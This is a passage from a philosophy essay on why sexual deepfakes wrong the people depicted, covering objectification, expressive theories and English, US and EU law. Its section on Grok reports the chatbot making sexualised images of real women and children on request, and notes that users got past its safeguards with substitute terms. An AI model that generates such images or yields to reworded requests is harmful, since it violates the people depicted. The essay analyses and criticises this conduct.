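But people who defend OnlyFans tend to say that sex is nothing special. If it is as ordinary as eating, a woman who sells videos of herself having sex does nothing more questionable than one who sells videos of herself eating. It is then hard to see why Alex acts worse than Charlie. If sex is a private expression of love, we can explain what is wrong with Alex's video, but we have to disapprove of OnlyFans as well. Räsänen does not say which view to give up. He adapts the argument from David Benatar, who raised the same problem for people who accept casual sex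 and think rape worse than other assaults.

Räsänen considers several explanations of why sexual deepfakes are wrong. Alex's video may damage Bella's reputation, but only because people wrongly think less of women who have sex on camera. Räsänen imagines a deeply racist society in which a deepfake of a man chatting to someone of another race would ruin him. The fault there seems to lie with the society, not the video's content. He also rejects the explanation that sexual deepfakes are wrong because they offend the victim's own belief that sex is special. That would make a deepfake of an OnlyFans model less wrong than one of a prime minister, which he doubts many people would accept. A third explanation, that such videos reinforce inequality between the sexes, would seem to permit sexual deepfakes of men.

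Räsänen's dilemma is easier to escape than he suggests, because it assumes that sex can be special only by being private and romantic. Some things are special mainly because it matters who decides what happens to them. A novelist does nothing wrong if she sells her diary to a newspaper, but printing it against her will is far worse than printing her shopping list. A defender of OnlyFans can hold that sex is special in the same way as the diary.

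Räsänen would reply that this only replaces one question with another. He discusses Fiona Woollard's view that sexual autonomy is more important than other kinds, and asks why it should be. He says the answer cannot simply be that sex involves our bodies, because grabbing a woman's arm also involves her body and is less bad than grabbing her breasts. The diary example does not answer the question either, because we mind about diaries for what they reveal, and B's video reveals nothing about A.

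### Whether consent and authority are enough

One answer to Räsänen is that B's video treats A as a thing for sexual use, while a video of her eating an apple normally doesn't. This answer doesn't assume that sex must be private or romantic. A woman who sells videos on OnlyFans decides to present herself as an object of desire, chooses how, and can stop. B makes that decision for A, knowing that she would refuse. The same could be true of the rich man, even if fewer people would think of him that way and he would have less to fear from those who did.

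Kirkpatrick relies on objectification to explain why B's video is so objectionable. His right against simulation applies equally to the apple video, but he describes the maker of the pornographic one as using A as a tool for his gratification and treating her as though she lacked self-determination, the first two features on Nussbaum's list. He also says that even a private sexual deepfake expresses "domination and disregard", and compares it with Langton's account of pornography as subordination. Benn thinks that other uses of people's pictures, such as advertising a product or illustrating a story about obesity, may also require their consent, so she too needs some way to explain why the sexual use is so serious.

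However, objectification alone could not explain why the deepfake is wrong. The man in the office did not seem to wrong his colleague if he would judge it unacceptable to act out his fantasy, and B might judge the same of his own. He may be appalled by the idea of touching A when she doesn't want him to. But he finds it acceptable to use her face for his sexual pleasure when he knows that she would object.

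Whether this amounts to treating *her* as a sexual object depends on whether one can do something to a person by doing something to her picture. If A has no more say over her photographs than over other people's memories of her, B has merely had an elaborate fantasy, and Story and Jenkins are right to doubt that he wrongs her. If she does have a say, he has overridden her wishes in a matter that was hers to decide, in order to use her sexually. Benn and Kirkpatrick give reasons to think that she has a say, but their reasons would not convince someone who sees no difference between B's video and a daydream.

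If this is right, A has a complaint because B needed her permission, and the complaint is serious because of what he did without it. Her complaint about the apple video would be trivial. Her complaint about the photorealistic painting would be nearly as serious as her complaint about the deepfake, whatever the painter's skill. If she had asked B to make the deepfake, perhaps as a present for a lover abroad, she would have no complaint, even if every frame were the same.

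## The deepfake that nobody looks at

In the original case, B chose A and made the video to watch it. Kirkpatrick considers two variations. In one, B makes the video but never watches it, so he never ends up seeing A as a sexual object. In the other, a lottery program picks A from a store of publicly available photographs, and B never learns whom the video shows.

We can combine the two. A man owns a program that holds public photographs of thousands of adults. One night it picks a woman at random, makes a realistic sexual video of her and saves it in a folder. The owner never opens the folder and never learns who she is. A year later the disk fails. Nobody else knew that the video existed.

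The video doesn't change her life, she never hears about it, and nobody sees her as a sexual object by watching it. The case also lacks what made B's conduct look so bad, because the owner gets no pleasure from this woman's face and doesn't know what she in particular would say.

If the owner still wrongs her, the wrong must lie in making the video. Kirkpatrick mentions that one might argue this could be "sufficient to endorse her sexualisation", though his own explanation is about her authority over her image. He replies only that such endorsement would not harm her welfare, since she never encounters the owner and the owner never deals with anyone else about her. This leaves open whether the endorsement wrongs her without harming her.

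### Harm that needs a viewer

Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues that deepfakes can affect viewers who know they are fake. Someone who watches a fake video of a politician falling over drunk may not believe it, but may still think of drunkenness whenever the politician appears. Harris thinks such associations can harm the people shown. In a note, he adds that they might also wrong those people regardless of further consequences, as some philosophers think beliefs can. Kirkpatrick has this account in mind when he considers whether B harms A by coming to see her as a sexual object.

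Harris also offers the account as part of an answer to the pervert's dilemma. If a video makes a deeper impression than a daydream, even on the person who made it, then B's video may change his view of A in a way that a fantasy would not. This is plausible as a generalisation, but it makes the moral difference depend on how the video or fantasy affects the particular man. Someone with a vivid imagination who returns to the same fantasy every night may form stronger associations than someone who watches a deepfake once.

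The lottery video creates no associations, because nobody watches it. Harris need not conclude that it is morally acceptable, since he accepts that using someone's image without consent may be wrong for other reasons. But an explanation based on what happens in a viewer's mind cannot provide those reasons.

### Expressive theories of wrong

On an expressive theory, an act can wrong someone because of the attitude it expresses towards her. Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, give the example of someone who doesn't visit his mother in hospital. He might stay away to avoid passing on an infection, or because he would find the visit unpleasant. He does the same thing in both cases. Avoiding unpleasantness is usually fine, but it is wrong to treat it as a good enough reason not to see his mother. Anderson and Pildes think we should act only on reasons that a person with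 the right attitudes towards others would accept.

People can express attitudes they don't feel. Legislators who deny black people the vote just to please white voters express contempt for black people, even if none of them feels any. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night to call a friend may not be thinking about the neighbours, and that is what makes it inconsiderate. Anderson and Pildes hold people responsible for the public meaning of their acts, which we work out by looking at an act in its context and not just by asking the agent.

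They say that the person on the receiving end suffers an "expressive harm". If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to pick them up, just as you would if the wind had blown them there. The expressive harm lies in the neighbours' disregard for you, which in everyday terms is a wrong rather than a harm.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that the linguistic meaning of a legal official's act has no fundamental bearing on whether the act is right. Anderson and Pildes reply that he confuses expressing an attitude with communicating it. To communicate an attitude, I must intend someone to recognise it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, but she doesn't want anyone to notice. The distinction matters here because the owner of the lottery program communicates nothing to anybody.

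### Whether an act without an audience has a meaning

According to Anderson and Pildes, people need not recognise what an act expresses, as long as they could recognise it. American businessmen once routinely complimented their female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this was respectful. Anderson and Pildes argue that it was insulting even then, because men did not treat one another this way at work and because it fitted a tradition of regarding women as decoration.

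By this standard, the lottery has a meaning, because anyone who found the program could work out what it was for. It doesn't seem to matter that the lottery was secret and the disk is gone, whereas the compliments were public and people could later learn to see them differently. A Holocaust joke told in an empty room leaves no trace either, but it still expresses contempt. It seems enough that anyone who heard it would have understood it.

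We can't determine what the lottery expresses from the video alone. A security company might run the same program to train software that detects deepfakes, and delete the videos unwatched. The people in them could still object to this use of their faces, but the company would not be suggesting that they are there for anyone's sexual use. To know whether the owner endorses that idea, we have to know why he runs the program.

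On some expressive theories, an act's meaning is not enough to make it wrong. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Demeaning and Wrongful Discrimination* (2008) that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people. According to Moreau's *Discrimination and Subordination*, Hellman thinks that demeaning someone requires both a message that the person is worth less than others and the power to put that person down. On this view, an employee who spits at his boss sends the message but lacks the power. Moreau replies that a white employee who spits at a black boss in front of white colleagues can lower the boss's social standing, because of the history between the two groups.

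The lottery video does not seem to demean the woman on either version. The owner may belong to a more powerful group than she does, but her standing stays the same, because nobody learns anything that could change how they treat her. In Moreau's example, by contrast, the colleagues are watching. Moreau adds that an act can subordinate people by confirming a low status they already have, but an unseen video confirms nothing to anyone. So Anderson and Pildes can condemn the lottery for what it expresses, but Hellman's account of demeaning probably does not apply to it.

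### The owner who thinks anyone will do

Perhaps the owner runs the program because he likes the idea that anyone with photographs online could end up in such a video. He thinks people's faces are there for sexual use, regardless of what those people want, and would say so if asked. In that case, he endorses treating anyone as a sexual object.

He can't excuse himself by saying that he had no particular woman in mind. An official who signs blank arrest warrants is responsible for the arrest of anyone whose name a clerk later fills in, even someone he has never heard of.

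It is less clear that his endorsement wrongs the woman the program picks. Imagine that a power cut stops the program just before it picks anyone. The owner has already endorsed treating everyone in the store this way, and if that wrongs them, it wrongs them all equally. Now suppose the power stays on and the program makes the video. If the woman in it has a complaint that the others lack, that complaint can't come from his endorsement, because he endorsed the same treatment of them. The difference is that a sexual video of her now exists and she never agreed to it.

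There might be a more personal wrong in the owner's reasons. Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, argue that discrimination can be wrong because of the discriminator's reasons, even if it is secret and leaves nobody worse off. In one of their examples, a racist millionaire giving away money picks names at random from a phone book but discards any he dislikes. He doesn't harm the people he rejects, since they had no claim to his money, but Slavny and Parr think he acts wrongly.

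The millionaire's random choice of names is innocent. He goes wrong when he reads a name and rejects it, and the person he rejects can object to what he thought of her in particular. The owner of the lottery program never reads a name. His fault is that he gives nobody's wishes any weight, and the people the program passes over can complain of this as much as the woman it selects.

The same attitude is more dangerous in someone who runs a service open to the public. If he advertises that he will make sexual videos of anyone whose photograph a customer uploads, he can't defend himself by saying that he never looks at the results, because he has publicly endorsed making them. The women in the videos can also object to the videos themselves and to any harm that follows.

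### The owner who does not check

A different owner has a program that combines photographs and phrases from the internet into random pictures. He knows that some of these will probably show real people in a sexual way. He could add a filter but doesn't bother, and he never looks at the pictures. He is reckless, because he knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. The owner of the lottery program does more than risk making sexual videos, since his program makes nothing else.

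Anderson and Pildes count reckless acts among those that can express a bad attitude. But recklessness normally expresses disregard, not approval. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't think it acceptable to run over children. Likewise, the reckless owner might be appalled if he saw one of the sexual pictures. He doesn't endorse treating anyone as a sexual object, though he evidently thinks that respecting other people's wishes isn't worth the trouble of adding a filter.

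His program might happen to make a sexual picture of the same woman. If she has a say over what people make from her photographs, he has overridden it just as the lottery program's owner has, though we would probably blame him less. So a maker's endorsement is not necessary for her to have this complaint.

If a general-purpose image service sometimes produces sexual pictures of real people, its operator's responsibility depends on what he knows and what he could easily do. He may have good reasons not to look at customers' pictures, just as a telephone company has for not listening to calls. But he can find out what the service does without looking at those pictures, by testing it himself and reading the complaints, and once women have complained, he can no longer say that he didn't know.

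He might avoid reading complaints so that he can go on saying it. This goes beyond ordinary carelessness, because he has decided to let the service keep making the pictures. He may still dislike them, but his decision is close to endorsement in practice.

### Whether somebody has to look

One could accept all this and still deny that either owner has objectified anyone. A video on a disk is stored data, and until somebody plays it, nobody sees the woman in it, as an object or otherwise. It would be a little strange to tell her that a man who had never heard of her had objectified her while he was asleep.

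But a picture can depict someone when nobody is looking at it. The *Mona Lisa* is still a picture of a woman when the Louvre is closed. The maker doesn't have to look either. A man who hides a camera on a timer in a changing room has photographed the people who undress there, even if he never develops the film, and they have a serious complaint against him. This shows that a man can make a sexual image of someone, and be responsible for it, without ever seeing her or the image. It doesn't prove that the lottery is wrong, because the man with the camera also intrudes on the people he photographs, which the owner of the lottery program does not.

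If depicting someone as a thing for sexual use objectifies her, the owner of the lottery program objectifies her when he runs it, because it was built to make such depictions. If objectification requires a viewer, it begins only when somebody opens the file, and whoever opens it is the one who objectifies her.

For an image service, this would mean that the customers objectify women and the operator only helps them. The operator would still be to blame, just as a locksmith would be for knowingly making keys for burglars. Customers of real services, such as the chatbot Grok, do look at the pictures, so it would often make little practical difference whether we said that the operator objectifies women or that he helps others do it.

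The descriptions have different implications when nobody opens a picture. Suppose a service makes twelve sexual pictures of a woman and the customer opens only one. If objectification requires a viewer, the other eleven do not objectify her. She would surely want all twelve deleted, but this doesn't prove that the unopened ones objectify her, because she may be worried that somebody will open them.

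### Objectification or a different wrong

When the power cut stops the draw, the owner has endorsed treating people as sexual objects but has not depicted anyone. If Director is right that it is wrong to endorse immoral ideas, the owner has done something wrong. But this seems better described as contempt for people in general than as objectification of any one of them, which would make endorsement without perception a different wrong from objectification.

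Once the program has made the video, the owner has depicted a particular woman as a thing for sexual use, and this is objectification even though nobody perceives it. As with B, whether he wrongs *her* depends on whether she has a say over what other people make from her photographs. If she doesn't, she has no more to complain about than the thousands of people the program didn't select. If she does, she has a complaint, but a smaller one than A's, because the owner has not used her for his own pleasure, as he would begin to do if he opened the folder and watched.

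## The sexualised images made with Grok, and the laws on making such images

The owner of the lottery program keeps his video where nobody will look at it, but around the turn of 2026 people used Grok to make sexual pictures of strangers publicly. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X and answers users who mention it in a post. After xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and girls with requests to undress them or put them in skimpier clothes, and Grok posted the results in the same thread.

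Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted to publish a fake sexual picture of a woman used to need a photograph of her and a program that could make the picture. He would then make it in private and post it elsewhere. On X, he could do all of this with a single public reply. Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, within weeks.

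On 9 and 14 January 2026, X announced two sets of restrictions, which limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers and introduced technical measures meant to stop users editing real people into revealing clothing. An independent audit of 43 incidents, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, found that users got past Grok's safeguards with substitute terms. The auditor argued that charging for the feature made money from it without addressing the danger. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. By May, EU lawmakers and governments had agreed to ban AI systems that make such images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

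### What Grok did after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues asked X for data through the official route for researchers, and X refused. They then set up ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and collect about twenty recent conversations on each visit. This gave them just over two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041.

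An AI model went through these conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to ask for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. To limit how many people had to see the pictures, a single researcher checked every flagged case. The researcher confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with an available image. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without those the figure is 2.94 per cent.

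These numbers depend on difficult judgements. Somebody who asks for a picture of "her" may have her permission, and somebody who writes "me" may be lying. Three of the researchers separately labelled a sample of 200 conversations and agreed fairly well, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a person was real or a picture was intimate. The sample also leaves out private use of Grok.

All the data come from after X announced its restrictions, so the restrictions did not stop the practice. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from before January, so they cannot tell whether the restrictions reduced it.

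Most users did not ask for pornography in so many words. They asked for changes to an existing photograph, often several at once:

| Type of request | Share of the 1,526 conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothes | 60.4 |
| A sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit | 54.1 |
| Removing clothes or exposing more of the body | 42.2 |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2 |
| A change of material, often to something transparent | 14.7 |
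| Larger breasts, buttocks or other body parts | 10.3 |
| Swimwear | 5.2 |

Fontana and colleagues doubt that filters for sexual words or nudity will catch much of the abuse, because an abusive request can look innocent on its own. A request to shorten a hem, for example, could come from a dressmaker. Recognising what is wrong with it requires knowing whose photograph it is and what the other requests in the conversation were.

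The requests came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of everyone in the sample who asked Grok for an image. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 86 per cent of the conversations concerned only one person, and about 81 per cent of the people depicted looked feminine. Roughly a quarter appeared to be private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model that sorted people into public roles matched the researchers' judgement only 52 per cent of the time. Celebrities appeared often, as did Donald Trump (in 20 conversations), and Musk was among the most frequent targets.

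### What the people in the pictures can complain of

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph on X, and a man she doesn't know replies by asking Grok to make her dress transparent. A minute later the picture appears under her post. She and her friends see it, some strangers enjoy it, and the man has shown everyone that he thinks it is acceptable to do this to her. The case involves harm, awareness, seeing-as and endorsement, as the job interview did.

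The harm can be severe. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which includes real intimate pictures as well as fakes. The interviewees described distress, isolation and a breakdown of their social lives. Some victims of sexual deepfakes have left their schools or jobs. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, add that victims often withdraw from online life for fear of more harassment, which silences women in particular.

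Researchers can learn little from interviews about victims who don't know the pictures exist. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, instead searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Some of these politicians may not have known about it.

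Shultz and colleagues found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight of the 50 politicians, all eight of them women. For 22 politicians, they found what they call gateway pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a program that digitally undresses people. In other cases, they found only a search result, and the content it pointed to may have disappeared or never existed.

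The owner of a gateway page can wrong a woman before anyone makes a picture of her, by naming her, inviting strangers to use her sexually and suggesting that this is acceptable. Unlike the people in the lottery owner's store before the draw, the politician already has a complaint of her own, because the page's owner singled her out. If nobody follows the link and she never hears of the page, it does not harm her in the everyday sense.

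The woman with the holiday photograph can likewise have several separate complaints. An employer might see the picture and decide not to hire her, which harms her even if she never finds out why. Or she might see the picture first and delete her post before anyone else looks. The man has then done to her what Bartky's harassers did, by making her see herself as he sees her. He chose to make the picture under her own post when he could have used a private program.

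A man who makes a sexualised picture of a woman need not see her as a sexual object himself. One user in the study by Fontana and colleagues wanted a picture of Trump in a gothic bunny costume, presumably as a joke. People can also make pictures of women as a joke, like the man who whistles on a dare, and the woman may find this at least as humiliating as being desired.

Some people object to such images for reasons other than harm. The journalist Samantha Cole asked pornography performers about deepfakes that put actresses' faces on performers' bodies. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) quotes one retired performer, Alia James, who said the videos show that some men see women only as objects to manipulate, and show "a complete lack of respect" for the performers and the actresses. One interview is slight evidence, but her complaint is about what the makers think they may do to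 women, and she could make it even if nobody lost a job or a friend because of the video.

### Tampering, self-representation and domination

Story and Jenkins, who doubted that making a secret deepfake is wrong in itself, have no such doubts about publishing one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. We have an interest in deciding for ourselves how we relate to other people.
2. Other people's relations with us depend on our social identity, which is roughly who they take us to be.
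3. We therefore have a right that nobody tamper with that identity.
4. Someone who deliberately spreads a false representation of a person, on a matter of social significance, tampers with it.
5. It is therefore wrong to publish a sexual deepfake of a living person without consent, unless something more important justifies it.

The fourth step allows for harmless fun. Someone put the actor Jim Carrey's face on Spider-Man, and Story and Jenkins see nothing wrong with this, because it makes no difference to Carrey's social life. They think deepfakes are especially worrying because people find them harder to doubt than a drawing or a rumour.

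This explains why publication matters so much, but it only partly fits the Grok pictures. Anyone who reads the thread can see the man's request and Grok's reply, so few people will believe that the woman wore a transparent dress on holiday. Story and Jenkins could answer, as Harris argues, that a realistic picture affects how people think of her even when they know it is fake. That is plausible, but her complaint doesn't seem to depend on it. If a former boyfriend published a real intimate photograph of her, it would misrepresent nothing, and she would object to it for many of the same reasons.

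De Ruiter (2021) puts more weight on what the person would agree to. In her view, deepfakes are distinctively wrong when they use digital data about someone's face or voice to portray her in ways she would not agree to. Our image and voice, she argues, are so closely tied to our identity that we have a fundamental moral right to protection against such manipulation. This right to digital self-representation can be violated even if no one is deceived. Unlike the right against tampering, it also seems to cover B's secret video, since he portrays A in a way she would refuse.

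De Ruiter's principle works for the holiday photograph, but it needs a limit. Politicians are usually unwilling to be made to look ridiculous, yet a realistic deepfake of a president dancing badly doesn't seem to violate a fundamental right. Unwillingness also can't explain why the transparent dress seems worse than Trump's bunny costume, since presumably neither person would agree to the picture. The costume mocks a man who holds great power, and few people will treat him as a sex object because of it. The woman has less power to dismiss the picture, and on Jütten's view the man imposes a status on her that many people are ready to accept.

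Rini and Cohen think sexual deepfakes objectify people in an unusually literal way. They describe Reddit users casually requesting videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Many of the results joined one woman's face to another's body, treating both as interchangeable parts. But the users also wanted specific women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances. Rini and Cohen take this as support for the feminist claim that, for some men, sexual domination is about power as much as pleasure. They call such deepfakes "virtual domination" because the maker has someone's likeness do whatever the maker wants.

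In 2022, Rini and Cohen expected that users would eventually be able to pose a woman's whole likeness as they liked, and a fifth of the sexualised conversations in the Grok study included a request to change the pose or angle. The name "domination" is still open to question, because a man who controls a picture of a woman does not necessarily control the woman. B's secret video gives him no power over A's will or emotions, so it is not domination in Tarasenko-Struc's sense. The man who replies to the holiday photograph may have such power, since he can frighten or humiliate the woman and perhaps drive her off X. So "virtual domination" describes public pictures better than secret ones, unless "virtual" means that the domination is only pretended.

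### Whether a label would help

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required that people be told when an image is a deepfake, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the main problem with sexual deepfakes were that viewers believe them, a clear label would solve most of it.

A label can prevent some harm. An employer who would have rejected the woman for posing in a transparent dress may reconsider on learning that she never did. But the Grok pictures appeared under the requests to make them, which served as a kind of label, and this did not reassure the people depicted. The labelling study that Brigham and colleagues mention also suggests that labels help little with sexual deepfakes. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, similarly places the central harm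 in making and circulating the images without consent rather than in deceiving viewers.

Rini and Cohen add that a fake can harm someone even if nobody believes it. They tell an almost certainly untrue story in which the American politician Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When an aide protested that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he wanted to make the man deny it. They then imagine a modern version with a deepfake. The politician tries to ignore the video, but comedians joke about it, interviewers hint at it, and he finally calls a press conference to deny it on live television.

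They call this an illocutionary harm, meaning that someone illegitimately forces a person to perform a speech act she doesn't want to perform. They think it mistreats her as a speaker, and that this wrong is more than distress or a damaged reputation. A label might spare her from having to say that the picture is fake, but she would still face questions about how she feels or whether she plans to sue.

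Labelling an image as fake may even make the maker's attitude plainer. Someone who finds an unlabelled picture of a woman in a transparent dress may think she posed for it. If the picture is labelled as fake, he knows that somebody wanted to see her that way and didn't bother to ask her. So a label can correct what viewers believe about her, but it doesn't supply her consent or withdraw the maker's endorsement.

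### What the laws require

Lawmakers have made different acts illegal. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers publishing the images, English law now covers making an image or asking for one, and the EU has banned certain tools. The table compares the main rules for images of adults.

| Law | Forbidden act | Consent | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (United States) | Publishing a sexual deepfake online | Person did not consent to publication | Knowing publication | Intent to harm, or actual harm |
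| Section 66E, Sexual Offences Act 2003 (England and Wales) | Creating the image | Person did not consent, and maker had no reasonable belief that she did | Intention to create it | None required |
| EU ban, for suppliers | Putting the AI system on the market or into service | No explicit consent from the person depicted | System is meant for this, or the result is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | None required |
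| EU ban, for users it covers | Using an AI system to make the image | As above | Purpose of making such material | None required |

The American crime comes closest to the claim that objectification is wrong only if it harms someone. The publisher must either intend to cause harm or cause it, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The Act also exempts images that are a matter of public concern. B commits no crime under the Act, because he publishes nothing. A man who posts a deepfake of a woman on an obscure forum also commits no crime under it if he doesn't intend to harm her, she never hears of it and she suffers no other harm.

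The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps only once somebody has found the image and reported it. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported images on X. X promptly removed the images reported for breach of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

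In England and Wales, the offence no longer depends on publication. The new section 66E, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that Parliament had anticipated the problem before the Grok pictures caused an outcry. But according to the online safety charity SWGfL, the offence came into effect only on 6 February 2026, too late for the first wave of pictures.

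An earlier amendment to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* would have made it an offence to create such an image with intent to cause "alarm, distress or humiliation". B would not have committed that offence, since he does everything he can to keep A from finding out. A user of X could also have said that he was only joking. The offence in section 66E depends on consent, whatever the motive, so it covers B's video even if only he ever sees it.

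It may also cover the photorealistic painting that was a problem for Kirkpatrick's theory. A purported intimate image is one that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and nobody could tell that painting from a photograph. The definition depends on how the picture looks, however it was made, so a crude cartoon would not count even if it were obscene.

The owner of the lottery program probably commits the offence too, because he deliberately runs a program that makes only sexual videos of real people. A court might still have to decide whether he intends to create an image "of another person" when he does not know who the person will be. The owner who fails to add a filter seems not to commit the offence, because it requires intention and he is only reckless.

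The Sexual Offences Act 2003 now also makes it an offence to request such an image, whether or not anyone makes it. So a man who asks Grok to undress a woman can commit a crime even if Grok refuses. In that case nobody has depicted her, and he has done her no harm that depends on an image, but he has tried to have one made. A reasonable excuse is a defence, which might protect a researcher testing Grok's safeguards.

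A further section, *Purported intimate image generators*, adds an offence of making or supplying a thing for use in creating such images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has a similar aim but a different structure. It bars suppliers from offering an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

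Suppliers also may not offer a general-purpose system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. This is close to the case of an image service whose operator avoids finding out what it makes. He can't excuse himself by saying he never wanted the sexual pictures, because the test is what he could foresee and what he did to prevent them. Possible safeguards mentioned in the regulation include filters and the refusal of certain requests. Suppliers should also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for a large company as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

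The ban also applies to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system to make such material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so the EU ban would not normally apply to B. He would instead be subject to his own country's criminal law.

The EU ban applies without proof that a particular image harmed anyone, although its preamble lists harm as a reason for the ban, alongside dignity, autonomy and private life. This is consistent, because many safety laws exist to prevent harm but also forbid acts that do none, as the rule against trespass does on Healey's view. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the ban through Parliament, gave a more expressive reason in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, saying that nudification apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. The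 regulation doesn't require that purpose either.

### What counts as intimate, and who made the picture

Many of the pictures people asked Grok for would fall outside the EU ban. The ban covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Pictures of someone in a bikini or an ordinary bunny suit are therefore usually allowed, though pictures of someone in a transparent dress may not be. X's January restrictions were broader as written, because they covered revealing clothing.

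A rule about body parts is easy to apply, but it matches the wrong only roughly. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* mentions AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some women may experience as a serious violation even though the pictures aren't sexually explicit. On de Ruiter's view, such a picture can violate the same right as a nude. But it need not present the woman as a thing for sexual use, so it may be a serious wrong without being sexual objectification. The bunny suit picture can be sexual objectification even though it shows none of the body parts the ban covers.

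A user types the request, xAI's model produces the image and the Grok account posts it, so it is also unclear who makes the picture. Ding and colleagues criticise several American states for criminalising the creation of such images without saying who in this chain counts as the creator. The most natural answer is that the user is responsible for choosing the woman, and the company for offering to make such images of anyone. English law can deal with the user through the offence of requesting such an image, and the EU ban deals with the company.

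Rules for suppliers risk covering too much or too little. Before the EU settled its text, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could reach too far, particularly for open-source AI, which others can download and change. It wanted the ban to cover only systems whose suppliers neither take adequate precautions nor respond to misuse. The final regulation partly meets this concern, since which measures count as reasonable depends on the system and how the supplier released it. Shultz and colleagues worry that the rules will cover too little. They want enforcement to reach gateway pages and the misuse of openly available models, because much of the material is on small sites outside Europe.

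### Whether making the image should be a crime

The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak argue that making a sexual deepfake without consent should be a crime even if nobody publishes it. They call this a new form of voyeurism. A man who secretly films a woman undressing wrongs her and commits a crime even if he never shows anyone the film, and they think the law should treat a man who makes a deepfake similarly.

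The man with the camera sees her body and B does not, which is an obvious objection to comparing them. But the case of the life model suggests that this may not be the most important difference, since the student behind the screen saw nothing new. If A has a similar say over sexual images of herself, B overrides it as soon as he makes the video. Otherwise the comparison with voyeurism fails, and the law has to be justified by the danger that the video will get out.

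That danger is a fairly good reason by itself. A victim usually can't undo publication, and it may be impossible to prove which of several people with a copy posted it first. The law often forbids risky acts, such as drunk driving, even when they cause no harm. But this argument would justify only a mild penalty for a man who took great care to keep his video secret, and no penalty for one who could somehow guarantee its secrecy.

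Defenders of free speech can argue that the state should leave private expression alone. In 1969, the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films in his own home. If he may watch them there, it seems odd to punish him for making one on his computer that nobody else will see. This argument has some force for people who regard B's video as an elaborate daydream, since Sher's worries about policing the mind would then apply to it. A ban on making such images could also restrict satire, because a comedian who makes a realistic sexual deepfake to mock a president might have a serious political point.

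The 1969 case did not involve a woman who objected to the use of her face, so it doesn't settle whether A has a complaint. The restriction on satire is also narrow. According to the EU regulation, its ban is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. The comedian may still say whatever he likes about the president, draw an obscene cartoon or hire an impersonator who stays clothed. American law allows him more, because it has an exception for matters of public concern. It would be sensible for English courts to treat real political satire as a possible excuse, but very few of the pictures people asked Grok for could qualify.

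Privacy is a better objection to the creation offence than free speech. The police could find most secret videos only by searching people's computers, and they shouldn't do that without good reason to suspect someone. In practice, they are likely to find such videos while investigating something else, or after a woman finds pictures of herself on her partner's laptop. If only publication were illegal, she would have to wait until he shared them before the police could act.

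## Synthetic sexual images of people who do not exist

English law and the EU ban protect the people shown in sexual deepfakes, so neither is likely to cover a picture of an adult who does not exist. Suppose a man asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a naked woman on a beach. He names nobody and uploads no photograph, and the woman in the picture looks like nobody he has seen. He keeps the picture for sexual pleasure.

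The woman in the image does not exist, so the man cannot override her wishes as B overrode A's. She also cannot lose a job, feel humiliated or find out about the image. As *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues, an image that depicts no real person invades nobody's privacy and violates nobody's bodily autonomy. If the man wrongs anyone, it must be someone other than the woman depicted.

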